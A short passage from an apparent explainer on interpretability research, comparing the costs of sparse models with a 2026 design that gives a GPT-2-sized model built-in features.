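Sparsity has much greater drawbacks than built-in concepts. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes what may be a more efficient design, a model the size of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) whose built-in features reduce performance only modestly.
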